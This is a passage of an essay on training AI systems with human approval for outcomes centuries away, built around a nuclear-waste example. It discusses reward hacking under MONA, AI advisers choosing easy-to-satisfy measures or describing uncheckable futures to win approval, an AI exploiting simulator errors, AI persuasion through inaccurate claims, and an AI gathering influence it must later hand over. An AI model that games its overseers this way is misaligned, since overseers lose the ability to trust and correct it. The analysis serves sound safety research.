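For outcomes 1,000 years away, developers who don't use approval would need a simulator or an earlier result that stands in for the distant one. MONA could be useful if they choose the earlier result. Suppose an AI adviser first proposes a way to measure safety and then gets a reward for recommending a policy that scores well on that measure. With ordinary training, it could learn to propose a measure that is easy to satisfy, such as the number of leaks in the first century. Under MONA it would gain nothing from this, because its reward for proposing the measure would depend only on how overseers judged the proposal.

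Those overseers would have to judge whether the measure protects people in the year 3000. They can approve a thousand-year plan as quickly as a plan for tomorrow because they never wait for an outcome. But their approval, like an ordinary label, will mix their forecasts with how much weight they give to different dates.

MONA would change very little for a single comparison of Seal and Store. When developers train a chatbot on ratings of separate answers, the rater already estimates how useful each answer will be, and the chatbot gets no credit for what happens afterwards.

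MONA worked despite random errors in the grid game, but overseers, like forecasters, can all make the same mistake about the far future. If they all expect people to go on guarding the casks, the AI will learn to pursue plans that depend on guards. Even if it had good evidence that the risk was higher, it would not be rewarded for acting on that evidence unless it could convince the overseers. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an AI to explain its actions before the overseer approves them, though they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. Like the dishonest shop assistant, the AI could then earn approval by describing a future that nobody can check.

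Farquhar and colleagues regard the flattery that RLHS corrects as a single-step problem. They argue that for AI systems far more capable than people, it would be safer to keep using foresight and address flattery in other ways, such as helping overseers evaluate answers. They also rank ways of producing approval by how well they protect against hacking. Overseers' own predictions are at the safe end. Predictions from a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, are less safe, and outcomes simulated with the AI's own plan are near the bottom, just above ordinary reinforcement learning.

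This ranking covers only hacking, and a method that is hard to hack can still rest on a bad forecast. Simulators have an advantage here because their assumptions are easier to examine than an overseer's, which stay hidden unless someone asks about them. A critic who doubts that governments will always obey their own laws can change that assumption in the simulator and see whether Store still does better. But an AI rewarded by a simulator will tend to find the simulator's errors, and a more capable AI will find more of them.

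Developers could combine the two methods by having overseers study many simulated histories before the AI proposes anything, then approve or reject its steps using their own judgment. The AI would have less opportunity to exploit the simulator, because its plans would never run in it. The overseers would know more about what could go wrong with each policy, but any mistake that all the histories shared would probably affect their approvals.

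## Would idealized deliberation give a better target?

An overseer's approval may rest on a bad forecast. Developers could instead train an AI to predict what the overseer would approve after idealized deliberation, a hypothetical process in which people judge with full information, clear reasoning and enough time. Nobody can carry out this process, so its supporters have to say what it involves and how an AI could learn what people would conclude.

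### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers first used idealization to explain what makes things right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine anyone's experience, has no personal stake in the outcome, is consistent, and is otherwise normal.

Later theories replaced the observer with an improved version of the person whose good is in question. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, a distinction that matters because the two have different needs. A fully informed Anna would not need a survey of the rock around a burial site, since she would already know the results, but she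 could advise the real Anna to order one. David Lewis (1989) held that something is valuable if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as we can.

Railton's account is about what is good for the person who gets the advice. The people most affected by Seal and Store are strangers in the year 3000, so an AI would need to know what an idealized Anna would want for them.

### Two proposed goals for an AI

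In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idea as the goal of a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The AI would study people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes these extrapolated people share.

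The AI uses three quantities to judge how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than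 guess.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely enough to write it as mathematics. The basic formula, as *Indirect decision theory* gives it, defines the utility of a world w by a hypothetical judgment:

U(w) = how good I would think w is after idealized reflection

Christiano's procedure starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The definition places this emulated person in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer, where they can simulate and consult other people and think for as long as they like. The AI adopts whatever values the person would finally settle on. It can reason about the likely result without running the process, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too long to write down.

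Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary, warns against running an AI with these values and presents the definition as something for critics to work on.

Both proposals rely on an argument with four premises:

1. People's present judgments contain errors.
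2. Ideal conditions would remove the errors.
3. The corrected judgments would agree well enough to guide a choice.
4. An AI could estimate what the corrected judgments would be.

### What counts as an error?

Some errors are plainly factual. For example, Chloe's forecast of 5 per cent is wrong if the true chance that people will abandon the casks is 50 per cent. It is much less clear whether Anna is wrong to give little weight to deaths 1,000 years from now.

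The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealization makes sense only if there is a right answer to find. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Ideal-adviser theories say that the adviser's preferences determine what is good for a person, so Enoch asks why those preferences should count for more than the person's actual ones.

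Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealizing gives people an accurate view of their options. Someone testing which ice cream they like best might clear their palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. This makes sense even though only their own taste determines their favourite.

Sobel's reply justifies giving Anna a clear picture of what a leak would do to a village in the year 3000, but not changing the weight she gives that harm if she still holds to it after seeing the picture. Developers could specify an ideal judge who is "free of bias", but they would first have to decide whether pure time preference is a bias.

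### Can one adviser compare very different lives?

Ideal conditions could also introduce new distortions. In 1994 Sobel argued that some lives can be understood only by living them, and that living one can prejudice a person's experience of another. Someone who has spent decades as a monk may be unable to learn what a life of casual pleasure is like for the people who enjoy it. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers the memories at the end. But a life may seem very different when the adviser remembers it alongside thousands of others. The adviser might also go mad, or become so used to perfection that an ordinary life no longer seems worth living.

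Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. An adviser who fully appreciated every life would need many incompatible characters, and it is hard to see which point of view the adviser could then use to compare the lives.

One reply is that advisers can judge lives they haven't lived if they have accurate descriptions of them. Most of us think we can judge heroin addiction without becoming addicted, and we wouldn't treat an addict's craving as decisive. This reply works well enough for Seal and Store if they differ only in how many people die. It is less convincing if the advisers have to compare whole societies, such as one organized around guarding the waste and one that has forgotten the waste exists.

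A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* suggested that Christiano's emulated person, shut away for decades to answer a moral question, might become mentally ill or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would start by making a pleasant place to work and finding some company. But Christiano also admitted that the person might change their view of whether hypothetical people matter after discovering that they were hypothetical themselves. People in the year 3000 are hypothetical to us too, so this change could affect the judgment the process was meant to improve.

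### Which ideal conditions?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to idealization, doubts that any version of it has special authority. Nobody with a human brain could hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines an adviser who started out as Carlsmith but now has a brain the size of a galaxy. The adviser wants to fill the world with tiny, intricate machines that compute something no human could understand, while Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. The adviser may have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith sees no fact that settles which.

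Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. They would call the book brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Full information seems to include the novel, but whether reading it is an improvement depends on when we ask the altruist.

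Facts alone can't settle which conditions are ideal, because they don't determine how much to trust a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. We might use the person's own views about how to deliberate, but those can be confused or mistaken. Using the views they would have after idealization is circular, because almost any process, including thorough brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves which hypothetical selves to listen to. For an AI, whoever writes the procedure would make that decision.

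### Would the corrected judgments agree?

The choice of procedure would matter less if every reasonable one reached the same conclusions. They might, but much of what people value seems to depend on the order in which they encounter books, friends and experiences. If Anna first studied collapsed empires, she might come to distrust institutions and then read every hopeful history skeptically. If she read the same books in reverse order, she could end up trusting institutions.

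Developers could consult several idealized versions of each person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested settling moral uncertainty with a kind of parliament, in which different views have delegates who vote and bargain. But the result can depend on the parliament's rules. Suppose three idealized Annas all accept Ben's forecast, but one gives deaths in 1,000 years full weight, another a tenth and the third a hundredth. Store wins a vote two to one. Seal wins if we average their valuations, as it did when we averaged those of the five judges who weighed distant deaths differently.

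A more cautious rule is to act only where the idealized versions agree. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so agreement can rule out some goals even if it can't pick the best one. All three Annas would reject pouring the waste into a river. Yudkowsky similarly makes it easier for distant future selves to veto the AI's actions than to command them. But the rule favours Store over Seal, because a country that does nothing until the three Annas agree will leave its fuel at the surface, which is roughly what Store does.

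### No ideal judge has left any labels

A reward model learns from examples, and there are no examples of judgments made under ideal conditions. Developers could study how real people's answers change as they deliberate and extend the trend. Suppose 25 per cent of judges choose Seal after one day of study, 30 per cent after two days and 35 per cent after four. The share rises by 5 points each time the period doubles. If that continued, 68 per cent would choose Seal after a year. But this curve, with t as the number of days, passes through exactly the same three points:

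percentage choosing Seal = 15 + 30t / (t + 2)

It never reaches 45. The same data are therefore consistent with either a large majority for Seal after a year or a permanent majority for Store. Much longer experiments could distinguish these two curves, but real people will always stop far short of ideal conditions.

Christiano's approach needs no labels because the AI works from a definition, but a precise definition can be useless in practice. A critic imagined replacing the brain data in *formalizing value extrapolation* with a short code that only an impossibly long search could turn back into the data. The AI's goal would be the same, but it couldn't use the definition to work out even that torture is bad. The real brain data would be easier to use, though perhaps still too hard for an early AI. Christiano suggested that the AI could use people's existing knowledge of each other, or ask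 them. Its first estimates would then depend on the ordinary human answers that idealization was supposed to improve.

*extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects instead that Christiano's definition leaves the hard work to emulated people without saying how they would do it. Christiano did this deliberately, because he thought people facing a catastrophe should leave philosophy to someone with more time. This division of labour is sensible if the emulated people can do the work, but the definition gives no way to tell whether they can.

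### Endless futures

Better judges would not remove every difficulty, because some reasonable principles conflict with each other. The simplest examples involve futures without an end. Let a list of numbers give the welfare of each generation in turn, and compare

A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

B = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

A is better for the first generation and worse for nobody, so A seems better. But both lists contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can rearrange either list to get the other. If it doesn't matter which generation gets which level of welfare, A and B are equally good.

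A judge can avoid this contradiction by ignoring only rearrangements that move a finite number of generations, because turning A into B requires moving infinitely many. Economists call this weaker rule finite anonymity. They use the name strong Pareto for the rule that a future is better if at least one generation gains and none loses. Some rankings satisfy both rules, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function assigning a real number to every infinite future can do so, even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

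The proof constructs too many futures for their scores to fit on a number line. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be all the fractions between 0 and 1. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the future in which generation n has welfare 1 if fₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same future with one generation's welfare raised from 0 to 1. Since y(p) is an improvement, it must score higher than x(p), which leaves a gap between the two scores.

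For any number q greater than p, every generation that has a 1 in x(p) also has a 1 in x(q), and so do infinitely many others. After at most one swap of two generations, x(q) is an improvement on y(p), so x(q) must have a higher score. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each real number p would have a different fraction in its gap. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist.

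A reward model that scores every endless future with a single number must therefore break one of the rules, however much training data it has. A discounted sum rises with every improvement but gives earlier generations more weight. A long-run average weights generations equally, but it gives both A and B a score of one half, so the first generation's gain doesn't change the score.

In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a weaker requirement, under which a single-number score has to be higher only when no generation loses and all but a finite number gain. A score can satisfy this and finite anonymity if the possible welfare levels contain no set ordered like the integers, which run on forever in both directions. The whole numbers from 0 to 100 meet this condition, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 don't, because they include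 a sequence that climbs forever towards 1 and falls forever towards 0. The weaker requirement also lets a score ignore any gain that reaches only finitely many generations, which could include every life that Seal saves.

Developers might use only a ranking, without a numerical score. But when the welfare levels do contain such a set, Dubey and Laguzzi show that every ranking satisfying their two rules is non-constructive, meaning that nobody can describe it explicitly. For a related family of rankings, *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) likewise finds that a numerical score is possible under the same conditions as an explicit description.

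One reply is that humanity's future may be finite, though this doesn't help a judge who gives any chance at all to an endless one. If humanity ended in the year 3000, adding up the welfare of the roughly 40 generations until then would satisfy both rules. The judge doesn't have to know the end date. If there is a constant 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, and a finite expected total of welfare is usually enough.

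Basu and Mitra's theorem is also about all possible endless futures, most of which are too irregular to describe. A reward model scores texts, and any ranking of texts can be turned into numbers. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to a model that compares Seal and Store up to the year 3000. The conflict between A and B is harder to avoid, because each can be written on one line and a judge cannot both ignore all rearrangements and count the first generation's gain.

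### Populations of different sizes

Finite futures are also hard to rank when they contain different numbers of people, as in any question about extinction. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a set of principles that each seem hard to reject. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) applies these theorems to the objectives of AI systems. One of the simplest theorems needs only four futures. The numbers in this version are invented, and welfare above 0 means a life is worth living.

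| Future | Population |
|---|---|
| Few | 1 million people at 100 |
| Mixed | The same million at 101, plus 1 trillion people at 1 |
| Level | Everyone in Mixed, but all at 2 |
| Raised | The same number of people as Level, but all at 3 |

Four principles rank these futures in a circle:

- Mixed is at least as good as Few, because the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
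- Level is at least as good as Mixed, because it removes a huge inequality and helps a trillion people at the expense of a million. (If a trillion isn't enough, we can add more.)
- Raised is better than Level, because everyone is better off.
- Few is at least as good as Raised, because a population with wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

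The first three principles together imply that Raised is better than Few, which contradicts the last. A judge who adds up welfare rejects the last principle and accepts the repugnant conclusion. A judge who goes by average welfare rejects the first, because the average falls from 100 in Few to about 1 in Mixed. Averaging also leads to what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add a few tortured people to a very happy population than to add a large number who are almost as happy as everyone else.

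Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people who hold all four principles will reveal the conflict in their pairwise choices. A Bradley–Terry reward model would still rank the four futures, and the mix of comparisons would help determine which principle the ranking violated.

The theorem doesn't rule out that ideal judges could decide after reflection that one of the principles is false, and some philosophers already accept the repugnant conclusion. But if some ideal judges gave up one principle and others gave up another, their corrected judgments about how bad extinction is would differ. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into an AI while people are so uncertain and divided.

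Eckersley instead proposes an objective that can be uncertain. In one form, the AI can say it doesn't know which of two futures is better. It must then be uncertain about at least two of the four comparisons. If it accepted the first three without doubt, it would have to conclude that Raised is better than Few, which would definitely break the last principle.

In another form, the AI gives each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one principle therefore has a 25 per cent chance or more of being broken. For a circle of n + 1 steps, the corresponding minimum is

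1 / (n + 1)

An AI with an uncertain objective still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask people to decide. Asking would help if its supervisors knew something the AI had missed. But it might not help the AI choose between Few and Raised, because the supervisors might well hold the same four principles that made the AI uncertain.

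## What does real deliberation do to people's views?

Nobody can carry out idealized deliberation, but people can study a question and discuss it for a few days before they answer. Developers could train a model on those answers instead of on first impressions. Whether this would help depends on how deliberation changes people's views. Their views may become more stable, so that they give the same answer months later. People may also come to agree more with each other, and their views may become better informed, drawing on more of the relevant facts and arguments.

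One of these changes can happen without the others. Suppose an engineer wrongly assures a panel that steel casks are safe for 1,000 years without inspection. If everyone then picks Store, and still picks it a year later, the panel's views are more alike and more stable but worse informed. A second panel might learn that people have to replace the casks, and then split between Seal and Store because its members weigh distant deaths differently.

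### Speaking for people who aren't born yet

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have developed Future Design, in which some participants in a discussion speak for an "imaginary future generation". Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the idea in a game with 180 students in *Negotiating with the future* (2016). Groups of three played one after another in chains of five groups, with each group standing for a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen under option A or 2,700 under option B, but choosing A cut both amounts by 900 yen for every later group. If every group chose A, the payment would fall to nothing by the fifth group, whereas every group would get 2,700 yen if they all chose B.

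In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, but was still paid from the present group's money. These groups chose B 60 per cent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) in the other chains. The representatives also influenced the other two members of their groups. Across these groups, 54 per cent of the members who weren't representatives favoured B by the end.

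Having a representative made views less alike. The share of groups that agreed with no opposing opinion fell from 72 to 46 per cent, and the average discussion lengthened from three and a half minutes to nearly six. Probably no one became better informed, because all the players already knew the payments. They must have given more weight to the later groups' money or felt pressure to play along. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. Groups could also see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. A useful comparison would have one member speak for the present group. If that reduced the share choosing B, it would suggest people were responding to whichever role the researchers created.

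In early 2017, 26 residents of Yahaba, a Japanese town of about 27,000 people, met three times for a Future Design exercise on public housing and facilities in 2050. They spoke first as themselves, then as residents of 2050 (wearing festival coats as a reminder), and finally from whichever viewpoint they preferred. Average agreement that people today are responsible for these issues rose from 3.25 out of 5 after the second meeting to 4.00 after the third. But only 20 people answered the last questionnaire, and no comparison group met three times without the role-play, so the extra discussion alone might explain the change.

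A larger experiment in Taiwan, *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), did have a comparison group. It surveyed 950 people online. About half imagined taking a time machine to 2050, described what they found, and then imagined returning as representatives of future generations. This group was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a carbon tax over no tax. However, the instructions reminded only this group that today's emissions affect the future climate, which could explain part of the difference. The order of the rows in the table describing the policies also changed the results for two of the four choices by about 7 points.

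Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had people play a version of the game alone after imagining what the next generation would ask of them, and found that this led to more sustainable choices. But Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in Bangladesh where imaginary future generations made little difference to city residents, and another where they had no effect on donations to environmental groups.

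### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced information, discusses it, and answers the same questions before and after. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one such poll, for which 523 registered American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who held different views. Another 844 people answered the questions but did not attend.

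Democrats and Republicans began at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 policy proposals. By the end of the weekend, their average answers were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some changes were very large, including a shift of 40 percentage points among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals. The control group hardly changed.

Ten months later, the voters had moved much of the way back to their original views, and the effect on their policy opinions seemed to disappear when the researchers compared them with the control group. Their voting plans still differed a year after the event, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend therefore had a lasting effect on voting plans, but apparently not on the policy answers that developers would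 want to collect.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversal undermines a deliberative poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. People later forget the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news sources. That is a reasonable defence if a government wants advice the following month. AI developers would have to choose between the answers people gave on the last day and the ones they gave ten months later.

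A second poll dealt with a longer-term problem, how to stop adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 962 Americans met online in September 2021 to discuss it. Stanford CDDRL's *Together For Our Planet* (2021) reports that opinions generally shifted in the same direction across party lines. In a question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute, the organizers also say they found the largest shifts among Republicans but didn't check later whether the changes had lasted.

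### Lectures and letters

Neither poll asked about people living centuries from now. *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports three experiments that did, with 2,846 Americans. Some participants watched ten minutes of a lecture by William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for longtermism, and in two of the experiments others read four pages of his book. The lecture raised agreement with longtermist statements in all three experiments, and the text raised it in one of the two that used it. In the third experiment, people who watched MacAskill scored 71 out of 100 on average, and those who watched an unrelated philosophy lecture scored 66.

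Both the lecture and the text led people to donate more of a possible $10 prize to a longtermist charity. But on the number-spotting task, people who watched the lecture did no more work for the charity than the control group.

In the third experiment, the lecture raised agreement by only 0.06 standard deviations for people living in 1,000 years, compared with 0.23 for people living in 10,000 years. It may mainly have convinced participants to treat very remote dates more like nearer ones. They heard only one side of the argument and answered straight afterwards, so we don't know whether they would have kept their new views after hearing a reply or a week later.

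Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether vivid stories change people's views. They gave 1,654 American parents a good and a bad climate scenario for 2050, either as a factual report or as AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. The letters from the parents' own future children did no better than the letters from strangers. This was a harder test than the donation experiment with the lecture, because Powdthavee and colleagues compared the letters with a report on the same subject, while Syropoulos and colleagues compared the lecture with a personality questionnaire.

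The letters also made the good scenario seem less likely, and people who thought it less likely tended to support the policies less. That pessimism may have cancelled out the effect of greater empathy, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Developers who recorded only the policy choice would have concluded that the letters changed nothing. The results leave out parents who didn't open both scenarios. More parents opened both in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

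### When an AI joins the discussion

AI could make deliberation cheaper. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to choose one. The members then criticize that statement, and the language model revises it. In the study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views tended to converge.

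Views became more alike, but not necessarily better informed. The reward model helps find wording that people will accept, and a vague statement about keeping nuclear waste safe could satisfy people who disagree about Seal and Store.

Software can also run a meeting without writing any of the content, as the online platform used in the 2021 climate poll did. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines whether automated deliberation could make large numbers of people more deliberative voters.

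An AI that supplies the arguments could have much more influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The AI models moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours.

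The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot.

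### Learning or persuasion?

Someone who changes their mind after talking with an AI may have learned something from a good argument, so the change isn't a bad sign in itself. Developers need to know whether the person was responding to good reasons or only to the AI's skill with words.

One way to find out is to have judges hear opposing arguments in different orders. Suppose one group talks to an AI that argues for Seal and then to one that argues for Store, while a second group talks to them in the opposite order. If 55 per cent of each group chooses Seal, the order made no difference. If 35 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second choose it, many judges are following whichever AI spoke last. Both AIs should make the same number of claims, or the longer case may win because of its length. Even then, the test would miss a mistake that both AIs made, such as a wrong figure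 for how long casks last.

Developers could also check whether the change lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This suggests most of the change was shallow, but people also forget things they have properly learned, as the voters in Dallas may have done. A false belief can also last for years if nobody corrects it.

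A third test is to ask judges whether they endorse the change in their views. Developers should first tell them which claims were false and what instructions the AI had, because false claims also left judges feeling that they had learned something. Developers should also ask judges, before the AI influences them, whether they would welcome being influenced in this way, since even hypothetical ideal judges might approve of whatever process had shaped them.

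For factual claims, researchers could run a more direct test by giving some judges a correct briefing and others a briefing with a few important errors, then correcting the errors. Judges who had relied on the false claims should change their answers, at least if the errors were big enough to affect the choice. Researchers can't correct valuations and date weights this way, so developers would have to rely on the other three tests for those. No published study seems to have applied all of them to outcomes centuries away.

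### What a deliberated dataset would need

A dataset of deliberated far-future judgments should include each judge's answers before the discussion, immediately afterwards and several months later. It also needs a control group that answers on the same dates without deliberating, because answers can change within days even without discussion, as they did in the kidney study. Recording forecasts, valuations and date weights separately would show whether a judge who switched from Store to Seal had learned that casks corrode or had come to care more about people in the year 3000.

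Developers should record what each judge read and heard, in what order, and which parts an AI wrote. If a claim later turns out to be false, they can find the judges who heard it and ask them again. Judges should answer in private and be able to say they have no view, because a group's agreed statement can hide dissent and uncertainty.

The dataset also has to record who deliberated together, because members of a group influence each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

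number of judges / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. If ρ were 0.1, the 523 voters in Dallas, in groups of 13, would provide about as much information as 238 independent judges. If they were in groups of five instead, the figure would be about 374.

The number of questions is a tighter limit. If each of the 523 voters rated all 47 proposals, they would produce about 24,600 ratings, but those ratings would cover only 47 questions. A reward model trained on them would have to extrapolate to how people would have deliberated about everything else.

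## Can the decisions be left to later people?

People in 2050 will know more than any panel today about how casks age and how well their own institutions work. An AI could be trained to leave the question of which future is best to them, an approach called deferral. Judges would reward the AI for plans that keep the next generation or two safe, informed and able to choose, instead of scoring outcomes in the year 3000.

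Neither policy in the nuclear example fits this target well, because Seal makes the fuel very hard to retrieve and Store gives later people no burial site if they want one. A third policy, Wait, would fit better. The country would keep the fuel in casks for 25 years, prepare a site, set aside the money for burial, and let people then decide whether to bury it. After 25 years, developers could check whether anyone had been harmed, whether good records existed, and whether the site was ready.

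### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more ambitious form of deferral. Their main subject is how to make an AI report honestly what it knows, for example that a thief has swapped a diamond for a fake and tampered with the camera. But honest answers wouldn't be enough for Anna to judge the distant future, because she may lack the concepts she would need. They therefore suggest that she judge only what she can understand:

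1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts what each would do to Anna over the next 24 hours. She asks it about these possible Annas, such as whether they are safe and have eaten.
2. She picks the one she would most like to make the next decision. This will usually be herself tomorrow, but she can choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser.
3. Her delegate picks the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a very long time. These people don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict their answers.
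4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Someone late in the chain judges the year 3000, after centuries of learning, so Anna never has to. The chain defines a goal by what wiser judges would say, as coherent extrapolated volition does, but each step is a choice that an ordinary person could make.

Christiano and colleagues think that, to leave decisions to people centuries away, an AI needs to predict only that those people will want to be alive, safe and able to act on whatever they decide. They don't expect it to predict those people's opinions in any detail. The AI would look after people, acquire "flexible influence" on their behalf, and use that influence once they had worked out what they wanted. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that we would accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for us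 to decide.

Gathering influence for later people is the most worrying part, because the AI must also hand it over to them. Christiano and colleagues think the AI has to plan into the far future only if it is competing with other AIs that seek power for themselves.

### Small errors and clever advertisements

A chain of daily choices from now to the year 3000 has about 356,000 links. Suppose each link has a one in a million chance of passing the decision to someone with worse judgment, and nobody ever recovers from such a mistake. The chance of reaching the year 3000 without a mistake is then 70 per cent. If the chance of a mistake at each link is one in 100,000, the chance of reaching the year 3000 without one falls to 3 per cent.

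Recovery makes a large difference. If p is the chance that a sound chain goes wrong at any link, and q is the chance that a faulty one recovers, the long-run share of time that the chain spends in a faulty state is

p / (p + q)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in 100, the share is about 1 per cent, even though mistakes are ten times as common as in the worse case above. The chain can therefore survive many mistakes if later delegates notice and reverse them, but it is much less likely to survive one that also makes people approve of what they have become.

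Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it. Everyone makes choices that shape who they will be tomorrow, and hopes the result will be good. That is a fair reply, but in ordinary life people make different mistakes and point out each other's. A single AI that predicts everyone's successors could make the same mistake at every step.

Someone could also manipulate the delegates deliberately. In the report's example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. The person could not have noticed anything wrong along the way, but five years later they decide that paperclips are wonderful and spend their time making them.

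The proposed defence is to compare this person with other versions of themselves. They had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement to see. If 999 of 1,000 versions who saw other advertisements think filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, the AI should distrust the one who disagrees, even if it can't explain how the manipulation worked.

But the unusual version is sometimes the sane one. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad and only the normal mixture kept them well, most of the possible versions would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions similar to those people are adapted to. It is unclear how to apply that rule to social conditions, since people in the year 3000 may live in a society unlike any before it. The defence also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened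 in many other circumstances, which may itself be an unsolved problem.

### A penalty for closing options

The delegation chain is only a definition, but researchers have built small agents that try to keep options open. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward that the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a. The penalty for an action adds up how much these totals differ from what they would be if the agent did nothing for one step:

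penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

The agent then tries to maximize

reward for the main goal − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

where λ sets how cautious it is.

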